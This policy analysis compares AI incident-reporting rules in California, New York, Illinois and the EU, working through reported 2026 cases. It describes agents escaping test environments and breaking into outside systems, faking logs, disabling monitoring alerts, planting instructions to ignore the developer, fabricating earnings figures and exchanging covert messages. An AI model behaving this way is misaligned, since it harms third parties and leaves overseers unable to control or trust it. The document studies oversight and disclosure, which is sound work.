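Anthropic's fourth case happened earlier, in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to quit eight times, but a configuration error prevented it. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that the model then found an outsider's machine, worked out a password, changed the machine's settings and read someone's personal information. It stopped only when it reached its usage limit. Anthropic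 missed these sessions in July and found them in August.

Anthropic says the models in all four cases were confused about where they were and weren't trying to deceive the company. No injury is known to have resulted. If Anthropic's account is right, these breaches are much further from meeting California's definition than the Hugging Face breach, where the faked logs at least raise the question of deception.

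OpenAI's German case became public on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents were responsible. Company officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting carried in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

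Meta disclosed on 5 August that its models had entered outside organisations' live systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported incidents months after they happened. In September, Google confirmed a case from a May test of its Gemini model.

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents reportedly got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to refer to the same event. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the state alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and the complaint mentions foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

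The table lists the dates. Where only the month of an event or discovery is public, the lag is a range from the shortest to the longest possible interval. "Unknown" marks a step with no date in the accounts above.

| Case | Event | Developer found it | Victim or government told | Made public | Event to publication | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three breaches | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | 91–120 days for the earliest | 6–7 days |
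| Anthropic, fourth breach | January | August | By 9 September; exact date unknown | 9 September, by Anthropic | 221–251 days | 9–39 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August, by Meta | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google, Gemini test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Google confirmed it in September; first publisher unknown | 93–152 days to the confirmation | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September, 84 days after the event | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
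| OpenAI, German wiki | May | Before publication; exact date unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers and Reuters | 96–126 days | Unknown |

The long lags have two causes. Anthropic was slow to find its breaches but quick to disclose the first three. It took about three or four months to notice the earliest one, then told the victims within four days and the public within a week. In the wiki case, OpenAI already knew what had happened, but the public heard it from someone else.

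A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the delay between discovery and disclosure. It would not have led Anthropic to discover its January breach any sooner. The breach went unnoticed in the company's records for at least six months because nobody had read the relevant sessions. There is no sign that Anthropic avoided looking, but the state laws do not require developers to look, so a developer that had never opened those records would have had nothing to report.

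The wiki episode might have been worth reporting as an early warning. Agents were posting to an outside website in May, before the attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. If OpenAI knew about the wiki by June, a rule requiring companies to report near misses could have alerted an official before the breach. The date OpenAI found out is not public, so this is a guess.

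The table can't show how common such intrusions are, because it contains only those that somebody found and made public. It probably also understates the usual delay before disclosure, because breaches that take longer to surface aren't in it yet. A breach from January 2026 that takes two years to surface won't appear in any table until January 2028. Comparing companies is also risky, because a developer that checks fewer records will have a shorter list. Anthropic accounts for four breaches partly because it reviewed so many sessions, and Google's single entry could reflect tight containment or a limited search.

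### California's lawsuit and the figure of 80

A lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough indication of how many of its incidents are missing from the public record. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, and his complaint says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The cases covered here total ten: the two OpenAI entries in the table, the Hugging Face case, an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository and the six cases that OpenAI published in September.

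It is unclear what the 80 incidents have in common. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported them itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent writing a file where it shouldn't. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That wording makes the cases sound more alike than the complaint establishes.

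If nobody was hurt in any of the 80 cases, the loss-of-control category in California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of them. The state learned the number only by investigating. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) dates the investigative subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October.

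The state also alleges that OpenAI, in its response, refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI sent publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" with high-level descriptions of selected security incidents. If this is accurate, OpenAI had written to outsiders about incidents more often than its public disclosures suggest, perhaps to warn the organisations affected. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, which would matter most for incidents with no outside victim.

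The lawsuit does not appear to rest on a failure to report under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites two laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the civil code's provision on public nuisance. The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53. Reuters also describes the two claims as misleading consumers about the safety of OpenAI's testing and creating a public nuisance. However, the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets plaintiffs bring in breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be part of the first claim without appearing in the caption.

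The state also comes close to alleging a breach of SB 53's separate duty to follow a published safety framework. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" on monitoring and containment, but in the complaint's introduction it treats the gap between policy and practice as deception of customers and the public.

The penalties suggest that the Attorney General did not see a missed report as his strongest case. According to IBTimes UK, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The maximum for one missed report under SB 53 is $1 million. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants court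 orders on how OpenAI tests its models and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than the fines. Still, if the Attorney General had been confident that the breach was reportable, he would have had a reason to say so prominently. His choice of claims is consistent with Cal OES's view that it was not reportable, but doesn't prove that he agrees.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying misbehaving agents, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's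 office and would continue to. His first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted similar intrusions, but it does not answer the complaint about withheld information. No court has ruled on these issues yet.

The Associated Press also highlights a passage in the lawsuit that bears more directly on SB 53 than the rest. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That could fall under California's deception category. Agents used internally are not obviously being evaluated, so the exclusion that complicates the Hugging Face case may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that switching off an alert is not deception, or that the discovery did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Whether OpenAI sent Cal OES a report is unknown.

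### OpenAI's own rules for disclosure

When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode, it promised to publish rules for deciding what to disclose. It published them eleven days later, on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. An incident doesn't have to cause harm or form part of a pattern to be covered, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

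Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether to publish. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

- "ready for disclosure", with a public report within six business days
- "minor investigation", with a report within 12 business days
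- "larger investigation", a slower track that generally applies to complex cases involving third parties

The slow track has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. If an employee wants a case published and is overruled, they can take it to senior leadership.

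The reports go to the public. OpenAI was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express, but in September these were only proposals.

Six reports accompanied the framework. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions to ignore its developer's messages into the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model that was asked for earnings figures searched public code for leaked API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a service), tried to use throwaway email accounts, and then made up the figures. Models in training runs that were supposed to be separate had also used an internal software repository to exchange messages.

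Probably none of these would be reportable in California. The instructions to ignore the developer come closest, since they look like an attempt to get around the developer's controls. But OpenAI could say with some confidence that a model cheating in training did not materially raise the risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI's framework therefore describes a much wider range of behavior as deserving attention than the statute does.

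OpenAI's commitment is weaker than SB 53's requirement. A developer that concludes an event meets SB 53's definition must report it, whereas OpenAI's staff decide whether each qualifying case "warrants" publication, and nobody can fine the company if they decide it doesn't. OpenAI's deadlines are also shortest for the least serious cases. Six business days is usually eight calendar days, which is within California's 15-day limit, and 12 business days is about 16. But a breach of another company's systems would normally go on the slow track. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

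Taking longer over such a case can be reasonable, because publishing too early can expose a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed, and a complicated attack takes time to reconstruct. These reasons justify holding back technical details, but they are less persuasive as reasons to set no deadline for even a short notice that something happened. OpenAI has left such a notice optional.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In it, the company says that its older Preparedness Framework, which guides its internal decisions, "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". This is not improper, and the company says its practices sometimes go beyond the law. But one event can now be a serious misalignment case under one OpenAI document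 and fall below the reporting threshold under another. Anyone looking for narrow classification would want to compare the labels an event receives under each document, which is difficult when incident reports to California are confidential.

Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have published comparable timetables. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. Anthropic has instead published accounts of its breaches as it found them and hired METR to investigate. The terms are broader than those OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face inquiry, because METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. Outsiders could learn more about a given case from such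 an inquiry than from a six-day notice, but only if Anthropic chooses to commission one each time.

### Whether the developers were forthcoming

The developers disclosed a lot that the law did not require. Anthropic is the strongest example, because it told two organisations about break-ins they had not noticed and then disclosed them publicly. Based on the cost comparison in the first section, one would have expected Anthropic to stay silent, since the break-ins were unlikely to be discovered and a court almost certainly would not have found a duty to report them. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth breach, in which its model had read someone's personal information.

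Disclosure was less risky for Anthropic than usual, however. By 30 July OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity, and a second company with the same problem looked less exceptional. Staying silent was also becoming riskier, because researchers were searching for traces of stray agents and, according to Mission Local, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. People who will sign such a letter may also be willing to talk about a concealed breach. These circumstances don't make Anthropic's disclosure insincere, but they make it weak evidence of what a developer would do in a year with less scrutiny.

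The Business Times notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including the one at RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. The earliest of the six cases it disclosed in September dates from October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, because it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. That explanation is believable for minor episodes, but it does not explain the wiki incident, which OpenAI knew about and decided not to disclose.

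Anthropic seems to have been late to look for incidents but open about what it found. OpenAI disclosed selectively at least until September, and it has not yet shown publicly how its new framework handles a serious case. The available dates are too few to judge Meta or Google.

No one has shown that an AI reporting law required a report here, so none of this amounts to evading one. The wiki episode still helps show how a developer classifies an awkward event. OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the activity was not a security incident and because it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The first reason relies on a narrow reading of "security incident", which OpenAI adopted when no fine was at stake. That reading was not absurd, since The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found that the episode did not fit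 neatly into the EU code's categories either.

The second reason is a problem for Arnold and Llerena's proposal to make unexpected events reportable, because a developer could argue that 17,000 posts on a stranger's website were nothing new. An agency with power over the reporting categories could reject that argument, but it would need to have received earlier reports to know which events were familiar.

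## New York's 72 hours against California's 15 days

From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York's legislature first paired the short deadline with a much wider definition of an incident. The wider definition was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, while the 72-hour deadline stayed.

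### How New York's definition became California's

The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 required developers to report a "safety incident". The law firm Willkie (2025) summarised this as a known case of "critical harm" or an event that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An event that hurt nobody could therefore be reportable if it showed that critical harm had become more likely.

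Only certain kinds of event counted as evidence of increased risk. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists theft and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among them. A developer had to notify the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of facts that would justify a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

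The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to be reportable under that text, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack another company. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach was evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe, but whether its agents had deceived it would not have mattered.

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, which gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required a report only when one had definitely happened. Legislators won back the 72 hours and the reasonable-belief standard but accepted California's definition. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

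The amendment widened the law in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50. Most of the other changes made underreporting easier. Reports now go to an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) instead of directly to the Attorney General. The amendment also removed a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers from retaliation, who are the people most likely to know when a company learned of an incident.

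The amendment also limited fines to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 2025 text had covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Route Fifty points out that many AI companies raise millions or billions from investors but earn little, so the state could not fine them.

Legislators and the governor did this narrowing in public, before any developer had an incident to report under the act. A developer that doesn't report an event covered only by the 2025 text isn't reading the act narrowly. Companies may have influenced the wording, though. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act, complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms." Route Fifty attributes significant changes in California's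 bill to pressure from AI developers. Lobbying for a narrow definition is lawful, and it is safer than later adopting a narrow reading that a court can reject.

### Comparing the three definitions

Arnold and Llerena are right that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. The four categories match word for word in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's act. The definitions of catastrophic risk differ only in whether numbers appear as words or figures, and all three acts exclude losses in share value from property damage.

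The differences are in the provisions around the definition.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that has not yet passed the computing threshold | Covered if it has begun training and intends to pass it | Same as California | No mention of intention |
| Location of the model | No express limit | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No express limit for incident reports |
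| University research | No exemption | Exempt at accredited New York institutions | No exemption |
| Incidents involving models below the frontier threshold | Voluntary reports encouraged | Not mentioned | Voluntary reports encouraged |

Because the two states' definitions match, a developer can't avoid a duty by choosing the state with narrower wording. New York's geographic limit may matter more. The RAISE Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally is not deployed. If the company also develops and runs that model entirely outside New York, the act does not apply to it, however serious the incident.

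DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as covering developers who make their models available in New York. The law's text also covers models developed or operating there, so an engineer running an unreleased model from a Manhattan office might be enough for the law to apply. In the Hugging Face case, one of OpenAI's two models was unreleased, so OpenAI could have argued that New York's law did not cover that model. The argument would not have worked for GPT-5.6 Sol if customers in New York were already using it.

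Agencies can also read the same words differently. Cal OES, California's emergency agency, considered the Hugging Face breach to be below the threshold. Neither DFS nor the Illinois Attorney General has to follow that view, but a developer that did not report in New York could cite it as evidence that its own reading was reasonable. This might not defeat a claim that the developer failed to report, but it could persuade a court to treat the violation as less severe and set a smaller fine. Matching definitions therefore prevent a developer from choosing the narrowest text, but they let it cite the most lenient agency's interpretation in every state.

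### What starts the clock

California's 15 days start when a developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not define discovery. New York requires a report within 72 hours of either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

A company controls when it makes a determination, but reasonable belief depends on the facts it has learned, whether or not it has drawn the obvious conclusion from them. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of an incident on a Monday, and the company's safety committee formally classifies it on Friday of the following week. The 72 hours end on the first Thursday if they run from reasonable belief, but 11 days later, on a Monday, if they run from the determination. That is only one day before California's deadline if discovery was on the original Monday.

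The word "or" leaves some doubt about which deadline applies. A developer could argue that it complies by meeting either one, so it may wait for its committee's determination. A court would probably reject this argument, because a reasonable belief nearly always comes before a determination, and the reasonable-belief wording would have almost no effect if developers could wait. DWT repeats both triggers without saying which prevails.

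The drafting history helps to explain the awkward wording. In the 2025 text, the deadline ran from when the developer learned of the incident or reasonably believed one had occurred. The governor's December 2025 statement, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), mentioned only 72 hours from when the developer "made or reached the determination". The enacted text includes both the governor's trigger and the legislators'.

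Illinois avoided the problem by using reasonable belief alone. Its developers must report within 72 hours to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The incident section has no start date of its own, so the state's default rule should apply. Under that rule, an act passed in the spring session normally takes effect the following January, so the section would take effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must also start filing disclosure statements. A cautious developer would prepare for that date rather than wait until 2028.

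Reasonable belief is the hardest of the three triggers to manipulate, but a developer can still manipulate it to some extent. The belief must be that a critical safety incident has occurred, which for the deception category means believing that each of its conditions holds. The developer must also have learned the facts, so evidence in an unread log probably does not start the reporting period.

All three states also require notice to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois notice as separate, so it doesn't replace the ordinary report.

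The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require harm that has already happened. The rule is therefore mostly useful for preventing further injuries. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to injure someone for the first time, the rule would not apply unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes.

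### The Hugging Face breach under all three laws

Suppose the breach was reportable and all three laws were in force in the summer of 2026. The deadline would have depended on which event counted as the start. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company attributed the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Hugging Face had published its notice four days earlier. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and METR published its findings about faked logs on 26 August.

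| Event that starts the clock | Date | New York and Illinois (72 hours) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects irregular activity | May, taken here as 31 May | 3 June | 15 June |
| Hugging Face publishes its notice | 16 July | 19 July | 31 July |
| OpenAI attributes the attack to its agents | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |
| METR publishes evidence of faked logs | 26 August | 29 August | 10 September |

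The choice of starting date can affect a reporting deadline more than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days. From the same starting date, New York's deadline falls 12 days before California's. Moving the start from 31 May to 20 July delays both deadlines by 50 days, and moving it again to 26 August adds another 37. A developer that persuaded New York to accept the August date would have until 29 August to report, 25 days after California's deadline based on the July attribution.

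The reporting clock could have started in May only if the irregular activity was itself a critical safety incident, since the attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet. If it was, even California's 15-day deadline would have required a report to officials at least two weeks before the attack. But a company can more easily say it had not yet discovered an incident when the warning sign is minor and ambiguous.

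Counting from Hugging Face's notice seems unfair to OpenAI unless the company already had reason to suspect its own agents. New York's deadline would then have been 19 July, a day before OpenAI linked the activity to them. The notice would be a stronger starting point if OpenAI's staff had read it and recognised the activity from their own test records.

For a breach of this kind, the reporting clock would most naturally start with the attribution on 20 July, but OpenAI could argue for a later date. The breach could qualify only under the deception category, and the best public evidence of deception came from the faked logs. OpenAI could say that it had no reasonable belief in a *reportable* incident until it learned about the faked logs. That argument would fail if its staff had seen the logs in July. The vague definition lets a developer dispute when the clock started as well as whether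 the event is reportable.

Speed itself would not have been a problem for OpenAI. It publicly announced its role on 21 July, one day after the attribution, and the announcement contained most of what a short state report would have needed.

### Whether the shortest deadline will govern

Each state keeps its own legal deadline, but a developer covered by all three laws will probably write one report within 72 hours and send it to every state. DWT advises companies to build their incident procedures around New York's deadline, and Cooley thinks a harmonised approach to New York and California is feasible as long as companies account for the differences. Once a company has written the New York report, sending it to California takes almost no extra work, and waiting another 12 days would mainly give the company time to revise its account.

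This applies to incidents that a company accepts are reportable. If the company disputes that an incident is reportable, a shorter deadline only means that it might be in breach sooner. And if the incident involves an internal model with no connection to New York, the practical deadline could be Illinois's 72 hours or, if Illinois's law doesn't cover it either, California's 15 days. California's deadline may soon stop being the longest, since Governor Newsom's advisers have recommended cutting it to 48 hours.

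New York's power to share reports gives companies another reason to report consistently. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) lets the DFS office send incident reports at its discretion to "other governmental entities", which seems to include agencies in other states. California and Illinois list the recipients as their own legislatures and governors, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, probably meaning only agencies within the state. DFS could therefore send a report to Cal OES, but Cal OES has no clear authority to send one to DFS.

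A developer that called an event severe in New York and minor in California could be found out, but only if DFS chose to share its copy. New York can also share summaries of risk assessments from internal use, which the sharing provisions in California and Illinois do not mention. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits, arguing that this information is "considerably less useful if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They expect the federal government to lead on serious national security risks and want it to receive what the states learn.

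### Short deadlines and thin reports

The main objection to a 72-hour deadline is that a company will know little by then and will write cautiously about what it does know. Its engineers may still be containing the incident when its lawyers need an explanation of why the event qualifies. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full account later, which would largely meet this objection.

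New York's act also makes defensive wording easier, because it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield interpret the governor's position as allowing companies to hedge about what they controlled and what a third party controlled. A report written that way might spend as much space on other people's mistakes as on the model's behaviour.

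These are reasonable concerns, but there is no evidence yet from AI reporting, because New York's deadline has not taken effect and California's reports are confidential. The main reason to expect thin reports is also how little the laws require companies to include, rather than the deadline. California requires the same "short and plain statement" within 15 days that New York requires within 72 hours, and all three states make later amendments optional. A company with a longer deadline may therefore learn more about an incident but doesn't have to report more.

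The acts also favour early reporting, because their good-faith exception covers mistaken statements about risk but not late reports. A developer with incomplete information is therefore legally safer filing a tentative report than waiting until it is sure, provided it describes its uncertainty honestly.

New York is best placed to add a compulsory second stage, because its DFS office can make rules. The office could require a brief notice at 72 hours and a full report a month later, or state that the 72 hours start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if it has not yet determined that one has. Cooley notes that DFS already has experience with cyber incident reports.

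The office could also try to require reports of near misses such as the Hugging Face breach, because its power to add requirements is "not limited to" information about critical safety incidents. A developer would probably object that this restores the definition that legislators removed in March. It is unclear whether the office will settle any of these points by rule before the act takes effect on 1 January.

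## Serious incidents under the European Union's AI Act

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Union, although California's officials concluded that their own law did not require it to. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company did not report two other incidents, at the RubyGems software repository and the German wiki. The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm than the American state laws, and some companies have as little as two days to report. The rules also contain several terms that no court has yet interpreted, which gives companies more to argue about.

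### The definition and the deadlines

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

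The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Act sets no minimum number of casualties or monetary threshold, so one badly injured person is enough for an incident to count as serious.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

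"Without undue delay" could mean a day or a month. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets more exact deadlines. Companies that sign the Code agree to send an initial report within a period that depends on the harm. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
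|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company doesn't need proof, because it must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. But if a company has read about a break-in elsewhere and has no idea that its own model was responsible, the period has not started.

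The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and what the company has done about it. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution, including a root cause analysis and any related pattern, such as data on near misses.

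This is far more than the "short and plain statement" California requires. Signatories must also investigate the causes of a serious incident and keep their records for at least five years. They also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

### Room to choose

Some events fit several tiers. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the staff have to cancel operations for a day. This might count as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which has a two-day deadline. It is also a cyberattack, which has a five-day deadline, and if a patient's condition worsens, it could be serious harm to health, which has a 15-day deadline. The Code has no rule for overlaps, but each deadline applies independently, so the company should have to meet the shortest one. A company that wanted more time could argue that the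 disruption was reversible, as most outages are, and that the breach itself was not "serious". The Code also allows exceptions to the deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

A more serious problem with the cybersecurity tier is that Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. A company could therefore argue that a cyberattack is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four harms, such as serious damage to property, and that the tier only shortens the deadline for reporting those attacks. The tier can also be read as a commitment to report every serious cybersecurity breach. This broader reading seems better, because signatories also agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the narrow reading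 is defensible, and it would exclude most of the intrusions that became public in 2026.

The causal test leaves a company less room for dispute. The company might blame a user's instructions or the victim's weak password, but "directly or indirectly" covers harm that a model caused together with something else. It is easier to dispute when the company became aware of an incident, because the company controls how quickly it connects an outside event to its model. Checking the news would not have helped Anthropic find the two break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed.

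Another choice arises when an incident involves two companies. For example, a software firm might build a tool on OpenAI's model to decide which patients a hospital should treat first, and a bad recommendation might injure someone. If the tool counts as a high-risk system, the software firm must report to a national authority under Article 73. OpenAI may also have to report to the AI Office under Article 55. Neither report replaces the other, but each company has a reason to attribute the failure to the other. OpenAI might never hear about the injury unless the software firm tells it.

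This is mostly a future problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

A company can also lawfully decline to sign the Code, which is the nearest thing in the EU to forum shopping. It must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but it has to convince the AI Office in some other way that it complies, and its only deadline is "without undue delay". If it reported a cyberattack after 12 days, the Commission would have to argue that this was too long, though the Commission could cite the five-day deadline that competitors accepted by signing.

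Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also lists Microsoft. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. There is no sign that it refused specifically to avoid the reporting deadlines, since the Code covers much else, including copyright.

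### Models that are still under test

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably put the breach outside the reporting duty, because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation and the model he blames for the attack was unreleased. He calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He notes that aviation investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

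The exemption covers only testing before release, so it should not protect a test of a released model. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already available in Europe. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters, but the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. OpenAI could still say that the unreleased model did the damage.

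The exemption also does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's evaluation arguably became such a test as soon as the agents reached the internet, although the phrase more naturally describes a test that somebody meant to run in those conditions. MLex (2026) considered it unclear how the exemption applies to an escaped model, and reported that the hacks had raised questions about whether the EU should update the Act.

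The Commission takes a broad view of the Act's scope. One official said the Act could apply if a model escaped from its test environment and this affected the EU market, according to Euronews reporting summarized in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab 48 reported. Lawyers have contested this view. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

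Signatories have less room to rely on the exemption, because they promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If a company tested only unreleased models and one of them escaped, the Commission might find it hard to fine the company for not reporting the escape, even if the company had signed the Code.

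### The Hugging Face breach, tier by tier

The table counts from 20 July, when OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents and so became "aware" of their involvement.

| Tier | Report due | Whether the breach fits |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, 2 days | 22 July | Probably not. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and no irreversible disruption is known |
| Cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 25 July | Yes, on the wider reading of the tier. The agents carried out a cyberattack on a real company |
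| Death, 10 days | 30 July | No |
| Health, rights, property or environment, 15 days | 4 August | Doubtful. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no serious financial loss is public |

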